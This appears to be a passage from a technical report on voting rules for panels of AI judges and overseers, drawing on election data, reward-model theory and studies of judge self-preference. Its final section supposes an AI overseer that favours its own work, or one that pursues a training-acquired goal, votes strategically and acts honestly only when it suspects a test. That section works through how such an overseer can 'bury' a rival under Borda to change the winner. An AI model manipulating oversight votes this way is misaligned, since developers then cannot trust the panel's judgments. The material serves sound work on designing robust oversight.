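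The weights can change the winner. B leads A in the example only because B does much better than A does against C. If A and B appear equally often, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and A comes first when C makes up less.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two equally common types of rater compare three responses. Raising one response's share of the responses drawn for comparison from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons. They also reanalysed a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which answer ranked first.

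If the developer picks pairs in another way, such as by comparing close rivals more often, each output is compared against a different mix of outputs. The function f then differs from output to output, and the proof no longer works. Identifying which rule a reward model applies therefore requires knowing how the developer chose the pairs.

### Majority labels and round robins

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, because every contest then counts as a complete win or loss and an output's total is the number of contests it wins. It also changes the winner in the example to A, which wins two contests, while B wins one and C wins none.

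Panels that choose among finished outputs may also use a round robin, which compares every pair. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a translation system that does this with one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which judges each pair in both orders. Each candidate's score is its wins minus its losses. The team calls this Copeland's method and traces it to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull.

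With only one judge, though, Copeland and Borda are nearly the same rule. If the judge's choices form a ranking, x's Borda score is the number of outputs ranked below it, which is also the number of contests x wins. With more judges, the rules can select different outputs. Borda adds up an output's wins across all judges, while Copeland settles each contest by majority and then counts the contests each output wins. With the five raters, Borda selects B and Copeland selects A. A developer who expands a one-judge round robin into a panel has to choose between the two rules, and the one-judge code doesn't show which was intended.

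The translation team also used a shortcut to reduce the number of calls to the judge. It had eight translations from each of two models, and a full round robin among all 16 would have taken 240 calls. The team instead found the best translation from each model and compared only those two with the other model's translations, which took 142 calls in total. This means a translation that comes second among its own model's eight cannot win, even if it would have come first in the full round robin.

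Collecting only pairwise choices rules out some methods. Suppose two overseers rank three outputs BAC and CAB. Every pairwise contest is a one-to-one tie, as it would be if they ranked them ABC and CBA. But A has no first places in the first case and B has none in the second, so plurality and IRV treat the two cases differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule that a developer can compute from the pairwise shares alone. Copeland and minimax also need only those shares.

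Developers also use "majority vote" to mean plurality. When Kohli's nine judges each chose one of three labels, the most common label won even if fewer than five judges had chosen it. Plurality can split votes between similar labels, just as it splits them between similar answers.

### Averaging scores

Many panels grade each output separately and take the mean, as Liu and colleagues did with two judges' scores from 1 to 5. The translation team also averaged human experts' scores from 0 to 100 when several experts had scored the same translation. Choosing the output with the highest mean is called score voting. Approval voting is score voting with only the scores 0 and 1, and Borda is score voting in which every overseer must space its scores evenly from first place to last.

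Without that restriction, the mean depends on how much better an overseer thinks one output is than another, so the same rankings can give different outputs the highest mean. Suppose the three raters who rank the outputs ABC give A 5, B 4 and C 1, while the other two give B 5, C 4 and A 1. B has the highest mean, 4.4, and A's is 3.4. If the three instead give A 5, B 2 and C 1, and the other two give B 4, C 3 and A 2, A has the highest mean, 3.8, and B's is 2.8.

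The mean also depends on how widely each overseer spreads its scores. An overseer that gives good outputs 5 and bad ones 1 has four times as much influence on the difference between two means as one that gives them 4 and 3. The extra influence may be useful if the first overseer is better at telling good from bad, but its wider spread could just result from how the model responds to the prompt. A designer can rescale each overseer's scores to the same spread, though this also removes any real difference in how far apart the overseers judge the outputs to be in quality.

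Pairwise choices cannot replace scores here because they don't record how strongly each rater prefers an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two raters who disagree about outputs x and y. If one rater values x 3 points above y and the other values it 1 point below, x has the higher mean. If the gaps are instead 1 point above and 3 points below, y has the higher mean. The raters split one to one both times, so no method of fitting scores to their choices can tell the two cases apart. A reward model trained by least squares to predict the raters' scores would learn the means. The same neural network can therefore apply either Borda or score voting, depending on the ballots and loss function used to train it.

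### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback compares responses in pairs instead of giving each one a score. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. The developer then looks for a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each response) that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. The best policy wins at least half the time against any other (*Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, 2026). In practice, developers approximate this policy by training a model against earlier versions of itself.

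Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this procedure's target is a known voting rule, maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each output a probability. We compare two lotteries by drawing one output from each and recording the margin by which the panel prefers the first. A lottery is maximal if its average margin is at least zero against every other lottery. Equivalently, a maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each secretly name an output, and the player whose output loses the pairwise contest gives the other points equal to the margin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming finds one quickly when the set of outputs is small.

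If there is a Condorcet winner, the optimal strategy is always to name it, so the lottery selects it with certainty. With the five raters, the lottery selects A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also proves that, when no contests are tied, the solution to Nash learning is a single response only if a Condorcet winner exists.

When the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability across the outputs in the cycle. In the panel of nine with a cycle, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, C 3/9 and B 1/9. Each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets the highest probability because the margin between B and C is the largest. A cannot beat this lottery because its gains and losses cancel. It gains 3 when it meets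 B, which happens one time in nine, and loses 1 when it meets C, which happens three times in nine.

The results of the experiment with colours matched the theory's predictions. With the five raters' ballots, a method from the Nash learning family chose A's colour almost every time. When the simulated raters' preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. The experiment used only three colours and a very small model, so it illustrates the difference between the rules but doesn't show that Nash learning makes a better assistant.

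Randomising makes most sense when a model answers the same question for many users, because no side then loses every time when preferences form a cycle. At a release gate, randomising would make the same action, with the same ballots, pass on some occasions and fail on others. Nash learning can also ignore a large minority. If 51% of raters prefer A to every alternative, A gets all the probability, and the other 49% have no effect on the result.

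### When the reward model cannot score every output freely

The Borda theorem assumes that each output can have any score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one output also changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version of this constraint, which they call linear social choice. Each output has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each overseer has its own weights, and the rule must produce one set of weights for everyone. Many rankings are impossible under any weights, so the usual voting rules may produce a ranking that the model cannot represent.

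Ge and colleagues test rules against two axioms. Pareto optimality, like Arrow's weak Pareto condition, requires the rewards to respect every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting violates both axioms, as does fitting with any other loss function in a broad convex family. A slightly simplified version of their example has three overseers and six outputs, three of which are near-copies of the other three. Here ε is a very small number.

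| Output | Features | Reward to two overseers, weights (1, 1) | Reward to the third, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward, weights near (0.47, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| A′ | (2−ε, 1) | 3−ε | −2+ε | just below A |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| B′ | (1−ε, 1) | 2−ε | −1+ε | just below B |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−ε, 2ε) | ε | ε | just below C |

All three overseers prefer C′ to C, but the fitted reward puts C above C′. Twelve of the 15 pairs compare outputs that are far apart, and these pairs determine the weights. On all of them, two overseers outvote the third, and the best fit places A, B and C at equal intervals. The first feature alone gives exactly this spacing, so the second gets a weight of almost zero. But two of the overseers prefer C′ because of the second feature. The comparison between C and C′ hardly affects the fit because their rewards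 are almost equal under any moderate weights. Pairwise majority consistency fails too, since the weights (1, 1) would have produced the majority's whole ranking.

Ge and colleagues show that fitting only the majority's choice in each pair restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy Pareto optimality in this setting, because such a rule treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one. When no weights can reproduce all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one, and that one may be unanimous.

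Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. It first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the output with the highest Copeland score among those that some permitted weights can put first, and fills each later place the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms, as well as the majority criterion and monotonicity. A computer can apply it by solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of outputs.

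Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and do not claim that it trains better models. One weakness is that a single dissenting or mistaken overseer removes the protection for an otherwise unanimous preference. Unanimity would almost never occur among thousands of raters but is much more common on small AI panels, so the rule may suit these panels better than the crowds of human raters for whom Ge and colleagues designed it.

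*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A Pareto failure then means that a response can get a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

They first proved that making the reward model more flexible does not solve the problem. Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters, even with only three voters and two features. The examples need more outputs as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d+1) + 2 outputs, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

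Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison has a direction and a length in the space of features. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs nobody compared, if at least two voters differ and the comparisons have the same length and cover all directions evenly. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough without equal lengths. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover the directions evenly. The theorem also assumes perfect coverage, which no finite dataset has.

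Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is worth having. If 51% of the votes favour one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first direction completely, and to switch completely to the second if two percentage points of the vote move. A compromise between the two may be better.

### Should training keep following Borda?

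Borda-like training is simple because it needs one score per response and a smooth loss function that standard methods can minimise. It also uses the size of each majority, which Copeland discards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it correctly ranks responses by their average values when disagreement comes from random errors that follow the same distribution for every response.

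However, a large majority may have only a weak preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, while the few who need the grant benefit enormously. Each pairwise choice counts as one vote regardless of how strong the preference is, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

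Borda can also fail when strength of preference and majority opinion favor the same output. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value output x at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values z at 2. Output x has the highest average value and beats both rivals by 60% to 40%. Borda still puts y first, because y beats z by 90% to 10%.

A related complaint is that Borda favours bland responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want short summaries, a third strongly want long ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although short and long ones both have a higher average value. A medium summary is a sensible compromise if everyone must receive the same one, but a poor choice if the aim is to maximise average value.

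Halpern and colleagues compare how many times higher the average value of the best response could be, in the worst case, than that of the response each method selects. When raters reliably notice differences in value, this ratio can be at least about twice as large for the Borda winner as for Nash learning, which achieves the best guarantee possible from one comparison per rater. This is an advantage for Nash learning, but a worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about how the methods perform on typical prompts.

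The most practical evidence against fitting one reward model to all the labels comes from data that mix different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for a mixture of the two, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on the mixture in 25.1%. A developer cannot use the harmlessness model alone, because its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as chance. But keeping the two sets of labels apart would at least let the developer decide how much helpfulness can offset harm, instead of having the Borda count determine it.

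## How often do voting paradoxes occur in real ballots?

Many cities and associations that let voters rank candidates publish the ballots, so researchers can recount them under any voting rule and see how often each failure would have occurred. In the largest such project, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy recounted about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists the political ones as 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) describes a report that adds more than 60 million simulated elections.

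The institute concludes that IRV and Condorcet methods perform best and pick the same winner in an overwhelming majority of real elections. Its summary gives no percentages, so the rates below come from papers on smaller sets of elections.

### Failure rates by rule

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 American IRV elections. It includes only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes, because the failures it examines cannot occur otherwise. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2 of the 181 elections that had one. Three elections had a spoiler, meaning one or more losing candidates whose removal would change the winner. In three elections, the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked them higher, and in two, a loser would have won if some voters had ranked them lower. One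 election had a no-show paradox, in which a group of voters would have got a result they preferred by not voting.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections under five versions of Borda. Three versions differ only in how they treat a ballot that ranks only some of the candidates. The averaged version shares the leftover points equally among the unranked candidates. The untreated and modified versions both give unranked candidates nothing, but the modified version also gives the first choice only as many points as the number of candidates the voter ranked. The other two versions put larger point gaps between the top ranks.

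| Rule | American elections | Missed Condorcet winner | Monotonicity failure | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 182, none with a first-round majority | 1.1% | 1.6% upward, 1.1% downward | 1.6% |
| Borda, averaged | 421 | 3.1% | Never | 4.3% |
| Borda, untreated | 421 | 4.8% | Never | 3.3% |
| Borda, modified | 421 | 5.5% | Never | 9.6% |
| Borda, gaps growing steadily | 421 | 3.3% | Never | 5.1% |
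| Borda, points doubling at each rank | 421 | 2.6% | Never | 4.8% |
| Minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs | 538 | Never | Never | 0.4% |

The last row follows from a count by Todd and Volić, who found a Condorcet winner in all but 2 of 538 American elections. Under a Condorcet method, removing losers cannot change the result if there is a Condorcet winner. If the majorities form a cycle instead, some candidate beats the winner head-to-head and would win if only those two remained.

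The table understates the difference between IRV and Borda. In 228 of Fox and Bruyns's elections, one candidate had a majority of first-place votes, and averaged Borda failed to elect that candidate only once. Its other 12 misses came from the 191 elections with a Condorcet winner but no majority winner, a rate of 6.3%, compared with 1.1% for IRV. All these voters expected an IRV count, so Borda's record might change if voters knew their rankings would be converted to points.

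Most local elections in Scotland fill several seats at once using the single transferable vote, a version of IRV for more than one winner. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) found some kind of monotonicity failure in 62 of 1,079 elections, with each kind occurring in about 1% to 4%. One kind, in which a candidate would win a seat if fewer seats were available, cannot affect a panel that selects a single output. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024), which also used the Scottish ballots, found that even when an election has several spoilers, removing them tends to lead to the same set of winners. Missed Condorcet winners are not a natural measure here, because a rule that fills several seats is not designed to find the best single candidate.

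### Alaska, August 2022

One of IRV's two misses in the American data was the special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

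| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,053 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,467 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,290 | Begich | – | – |
| 34,049 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,652 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,272 | Palin | – | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,645 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,747 | Peltola | – | – |

Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. IRV therefore eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich would have beaten either opponent head-to-head, Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin, who lost to both of the others, was a spoiler, since Begich would have beaten Peltola without her in the race.

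Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have had 52,973 first-place votes, fewer than Begich, and IRV would have eliminated her. Begich would then have beaten Peltola in the final round by 87,859 to 85,451. Any number of such voters from 5,164 to 8,407 would have had this effect. With fewer, Begich would not have passed Palin, and with more, he would not have beaten Peltola.

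The no-show paradox has the same cause. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, IRV would have eliminated Palin before Begich, and Begich, their second choice, would have beaten Peltola, their last choice.

All five versions of Borda in Fox and Bruyns's study select Begich, as does every Condorcet method. Graham-Squire and McCune nevertheless think Peltola's supporters would have had a reasonable complaint if Begich had won, because she had by far the most first-place votes. They attribute the paradoxes to a close race in which two Republicans split their party's vote and one of them was unusually polarising. When the same three candidates stood again in November with one minor rival, Peltola was the Condorcet winner and none of the failures occurred.

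Scaled down to nine ballots, the first-place votes in August split roughly four for Peltola, three for Palin and two for Begich. The nine-overseer panel in the section on how the rules work, where IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner, had the same split. Thousands of Alaskans would have had to change their ballots to reverse the order of elimination, whereas on the panel only one or two overseers would.

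### Close contests and short ballots

The rules usually agree when one candidate is far ahead. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) found that disagreements were concentrated in elections where the top two candidates had similar Borda scores. James Bray won the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, which had 13,318 voters. He was also the Condorcet winner, but he led his closest rival by only 51% to 49%, and Borda would have selected the rival by 39,518 points to 39,424.

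Calia and colleagues also compared 452 political elections with 69 elections in trade unions and similar organisations, which generally had fewer voters. The table gives the share of Condorcet winners that each rule missed.

| Rule | Political elections | Smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| Borda | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| IRV | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The second column is based on only 66 elections with a Condorcet winner. Plurality failed to elect that winner in 12 of them, Borda in 7 and IRV in 1. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political data contain more one-sided races, so the difference between the columns may reflect how close the elections were more than how large they were. They also searched 444 political and large organisational elections for spoilers, meaning individual candidates whose removal would change the winner, and found 29 under plurality, 8 under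 Borda and 5 under IRV.

The electorates closest in size to an AI panel are the baseball writers who vote for annual awards. Calia and colleagues examined 77 of these votes. All the rules they studied agreed in 72 of them, and only two votes had no Condorcet winner. One disagreement was over a 2016 pitching award with 30 voters. Justin Verlander had six more first-place votes than anyone else, but every voter who did not put him first ranked Rick Porcello above him, so Porcello won their head-to-head contest 16 to 14. Plurality would have selected Verlander, while IRV, Borda and Condorcet methods would have selected Porcello.

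Calia and colleagues attribute the high agreement mainly to the writers' association publishing each writer's name, which may push writers towards a consensus. The writers also judge players on the same public record of performance, so their task is more like estimating a fact than choosing a mayor.

Short ballots are another reason the rules agree so often in public elections. Across 430 elections, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. If every voter did so, all the rules would give the same result as plurality. Calia and colleagues conjecture that disagreements between the rules become more common as more voters complete their rankings.

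Simulations by McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, gave a similar result. McCune and colleagues used a large American survey to place voters on a left-right line, then measured how far each rule's winner stood from the median voter. In earlier simulations, where every voter ranked every candidate, Condorcet methods elected much more moderate winners than IRV. The difference largely disappeared when they added ballots that ranked only some candidates and other realistic behaviour.

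A panel of language models can rank every output every time, so it is more like the earlier simulations than a real electorate. IRV may therefore miss the Condorcet winner on such a panel more often than the 1.1% in American elections suggests. But complete rankings remove IRV's most common shortcoming in practice, which is that the winner ends up with less than half of all the votes cast. This happened in 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, because so many ballots ranked neither of the last two candidates.

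### Cycles in elections and national surveys

Cycles are very rare in political elections. Besides the two American elections without a Condorcet winner, Todd and Volić found 14 among 1,070 Scottish elections and none among 328 Australian ones. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze chose the same winner in all 16 of these elections, apart from complications with ties.

Both American exceptions were cycles that depended on a tiny majority. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Eight voters could have broken the cycle by moving Arab above Worlobah. In a 2022 Oakland school board election with about 26,400 voters, the narrowest of the three majorities was 46 votes.

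Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national surveys from 59 countries, taken after elections between 1996 and 2021. Respondents, about 1,730 per survey on average, rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference. Only one survey, from Peru's 2011 presidential election, lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle.

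Even that cycle may have been an accident of sampling. When Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian responses, about 70% had no cycle. Tied ratings might also have concealed cycles in other elections, so they broke the ties by adding small random amounts to every rating. Only four elections, including Peru's, then had cycles in more than 5% of repetitions.

A cycle can also occur among losing candidates. McCune and McCune report two New York City primaries from 2021 that had both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the losers. Such a cycle matters when a developer wants a full ranking of models, but not when a panel sends one answer to a user. Barbaro and Kurella checked every set of three candidates in their surveys and found cycles in 5 of 8,099, or 0.06%.

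They suggest that cycles are rare because voters judge parties largely by ideology. Voters' preferences would then be largely single-peaked, the pattern from the first section that prevents cycles. In their data, each extra point of distance between a voter and a party on an 11-point left-right scale lowered the voter's rating of that party by about 0.46 points. They could not test the explanation directly because they had almost no cycles to compare with the other cases.

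### Why small online polls so often lack a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. The other 5,884 could have had cycles, ties or both, but they do not report how many had each. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, while the American elections averaged 70,794 voters and five candidates.

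Ballots drawn at random help to separate the possible causes. Under the impartial culture model, each voter picks one of the possible rankings with equal probability, as if by rolling a die. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, describe this as a worst case, because it makes every contest extremely close. With three options, the chance that no option beats both of the others is as follows:

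| Number of random ballots | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 41.7% |
| Very many | 8.8% |

The jump between nine and ten ballots comes from ties. Ten voters split five to five on any pair about a quarter of the time, whereas nine voters cannot split evenly. Small polls with an even number of voters, or with voters who rank options equal, therefore often lack a strict Condorcet winner even without a cycle. In an electorate of 70,000, an exact tie is very unlikely.

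Having fewer voters does not in itself make cycles more common. On random ballots, they are slightly rarer with nine voters than with very many. Calia and colleagues' small electorates also had a Condorcet winner much more often than the online polls did, in 66 of the 69 organisational elections and 75 of the 77 baseball votes.

When ballots are random and there are very many voters, the chance of having no Condorcet winner rises from 8.8% with three options to about 25% with five and 45% with nine. American elections average five candidates but lack a Condorcet winner only 0.4% of the time, so extra options seem to matter much less when voters judge them along a shared dimension.

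The remaining likely causes are ties and the kind of option people vote on. People use online polls to choose things like restaurants, dates or names, which have no agreed order from left to right. Their preferences still aren't random, since even with all the ties, the 26% rate is well below the 45% that random ballots would give with nine options. Counting ties and cycles separately would show how much each contributes.

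McCune and Wilson calculated that on random ballots with three candidates and very many voters, IRV selects the candidate that the most voters rank last 7.2% of the time. They proved that this cannot happen when preferences are single-peaked and all voters rank every candidate.

### Cycles in language models' judgments

Cycles seem far more common when language models compare outputs. A preference graph records which output won each comparison for one task. A 2024 study of language model judges found cycles in 64% of these graphs for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and in 38% for MATH, a set of competition problems. In Gupta and Kumar's 2026 experiment, described in the first section, cycles occurred for between a third and a half of documents.

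We cannot compare these figures directly with the 0.4% for American elections, partly because they count different things. A graph counts as cyclic if it contains any cycle, even among the worst outputs, whereas an election counts as lacking a Condorcet winner only if no candidate beats all the others. Counting cycles in sets of three outputs gives a fairer comparison. Gupta and Kumar's judges produce cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets, which is at least 13 times the rate in Barbaro and Kurella's surveys but well below the 25% that a judge would produce by flipping a coin for each pair.

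The more important difference is that Gupta and Kumar measured cycles within one judge's choices. An election cycle comes from combining ballots that are each consistent, while a judge's cycle means that its own choices are inconsistent, even if nobody disagrees with it. Barbaro and Kurella's respondents could not produce such cycles because they gave each party a single rating.

Voting can remove cycles that come from random errors. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and each judge picks the better output in any pair 80% of the time, with independent errors. A single judge's three choices form a cycle 16% of the time. With nine such judges, each majority is right about 98% of the time, and the majorities form a cycle only 1.9% of the time. But if all the judges wrongly prefer C to A and judge the other two pairs correctly, the majorities still form a cycle.

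Majority voting can also create a cycle when no individual judge has one, as in Condorcet's example with three voters. A developer should therefore count cycles both within each judge's choices and in the panel's majorities. If individual judges are often inconsistent but the majorities aren't, the panel is averaging out noise. If the judges are consistent but the majorities still form a cycle, the judges probably weigh qualities differently, and repeating the comparisons will not help.

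Asking each judge for a full ranking makes cycles within a ballot impossible, but it doesn't make the judge more certain. A judge that would have chosen inconsistently among three similar answers must still put them in some order, and that order may change the next time it is asked.

### Which findings apply to a panel of nine?

In both political elections and smaller organisations, IRV missed the fewest Condorcet winners, Borda missed more and plurality missed the most. This order probably carries over better than the rates do, because it comes from how the rules count ballots, which does not depend on the size of the electorate.

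The low failure rates are less likely to carry over to AI panels, because many elections are one-sided. A panel that picks among eight samples from one model will often face several answers of similar quality, so its decisions will resemble the closest elections. McCune and Graham-Squire cite theoretical estimates that upward monotonicity failures could occur in up to 51% of IRV elections when the top three candidates are virtually tied. That is an extreme case, but it is a better warning for such a panel than the 1.6% from American elections.

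Cycles should also be rare when overseers judge outputs mainly on one shared quality, such as whether a proof is correct or how cautious a response is, but they may be more common when some overseers value brevity, others completeness and others tone. If nine overseers ranked outputs completely at random, there would be no Condorcet winner 7.8% of the time with three outputs and more than a third of the time with eight. Real overseers agree more than this, so a Condorcet winner should usually be more likely. Ties can make one much less likely on an even-sized panel, which is a good reason to prefer nine overseers to ten.

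A panel of nine can also have a clear Condorcet winner that a larger panel would reject. Suppose 55% of the overseers a developer could choose from prefer B to A. If the developer picks nine at random, there is a 38% chance that most of them prefer A. With 1,730, the average size of Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the chance is less than one in 10,000. When a small panel makes close decisions, the choice of overseers may therefore change the winner more often than the choice between IRV and a Condorcet method.

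Developers can measure most of these rates themselves. A panel that judges thousands of prompts produces thousands of sets of ballots, and recounting the saved ballots under several rules takes almost no compute. The recount would show how often the rules disagree and how often there is no Condorcet winner. For tasks with known answers, it would also show which rule is right more often when they disagree, which can't be learned from election data.

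## Which rules can a single dishonest overseer exploit?

Recounting saved ballots shows which rule works best only if the ballots match what the overseers actually judged. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost any rule, an overseer can sometimes gain by misreporting. But rules differ greatly in how often one false ballot can change the winner, and in how much an overseer must know to find such a ballot.

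### Why a ballot may not match a judgment

One possible reason is that an overseer favours its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so the models probably favour a familiar style or approach rather than a name.

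A bias of this size can change a close result. Sol's answers had a mean rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5's 4.39. If we leave out each model's ranking of its own answers, Sol's mean rank becomes about 4.67 and Sonnet's about 4.47, which reverses their order. The same bias would affect Borda, which orders outputs by mean rank. Claude Opus 5 comes first by a wide margin with or without the self-rankings. *GAUGE* (2026) found that an Anthropic judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points more than an OpenAI judge did, on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in much the same order.

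A model that favours its own answers isn't necessarily dishonest. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unsure which answer is better. When they accounted for how often such a model also preferred another model's wrong answer, about half of the earlier self-preference findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Ansari and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. However, doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so their results don't establish whether a model or its seven rivals ranked an answer more accurately.

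*LLMs Judge Themselves* tests a simple remedy: treating each model's ranking of itself as missing before applying Kemeny. This may not go far enough, because Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. *DLawBench* removes this bias too by excluding every judge from the developer of the model being judged.

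An overseer might also pursue a goal it acquired in training, such as keeping a particular model in use, and vote for whichever output serves that goal. This is hard to measure because such an overseer could vote honestly whenever it suspected it was being tested.

Other overseers malfunction. A judge may refuse to answer or reply in a format that the developer's code cannot read, and the code may then record a zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, found that the average rate of unreadable replies was 0.59% on one dataset and 3.38% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time. Unlike a faulty judge, an overseer with a goal can choose its ballot to suit the voting rule, and burying is one of the simplest ways to do it.

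### Burying a rival under Borda

Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one honestly judges it. Suppose five overseers judge four answers. Three rank them ABCD and two rank them BACD. Under Borda, A beats B by 13 points to 12. If one of the two overseers who prefer B submits BCDA instead, A loses two points and B wins 12 to 11. That overseer can rank D, which it considers the worst answer, above A without risk because D has no chance of winning.

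| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 | A |
| One overseer buries A | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
| All five bury their main rival | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |

The last row shows what happens if everyone does the same, so that three overseers submit ACDB and two submit BCDA. C wins, although every overseer thinks both A and B are better.

Plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods still elect A when one overseer buries it. A has three of the five first-place votes, so it wins under plurality and in the first round of IRV. It also beats B three to two, and C and D four to one each, so it remains the Condorcet winner.

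Borda gives a dishonest overseer more power as the number of outputs grows, because the overseer can rank more of them between its favourite and the rival. Suppose seven overseers judge eight outputs. Six rank A first and B second, and the seventh prefers B. If the seventh honestly ranks A second, A wins by 48 points to 43. If it ranks A last, B wins by 43 points to 42, even though six of the seven overseers ranked A first.

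Under approval voting, an overseer may not need to misreport its ranking to change the result. If all five overseers in the first example approve both A and B, the two answers tie. One overseer that ranks B first can make B the sole winner by approving only B, which is still consistent with its real ranking.

### How one ballot can change an IRV or Condorcet result

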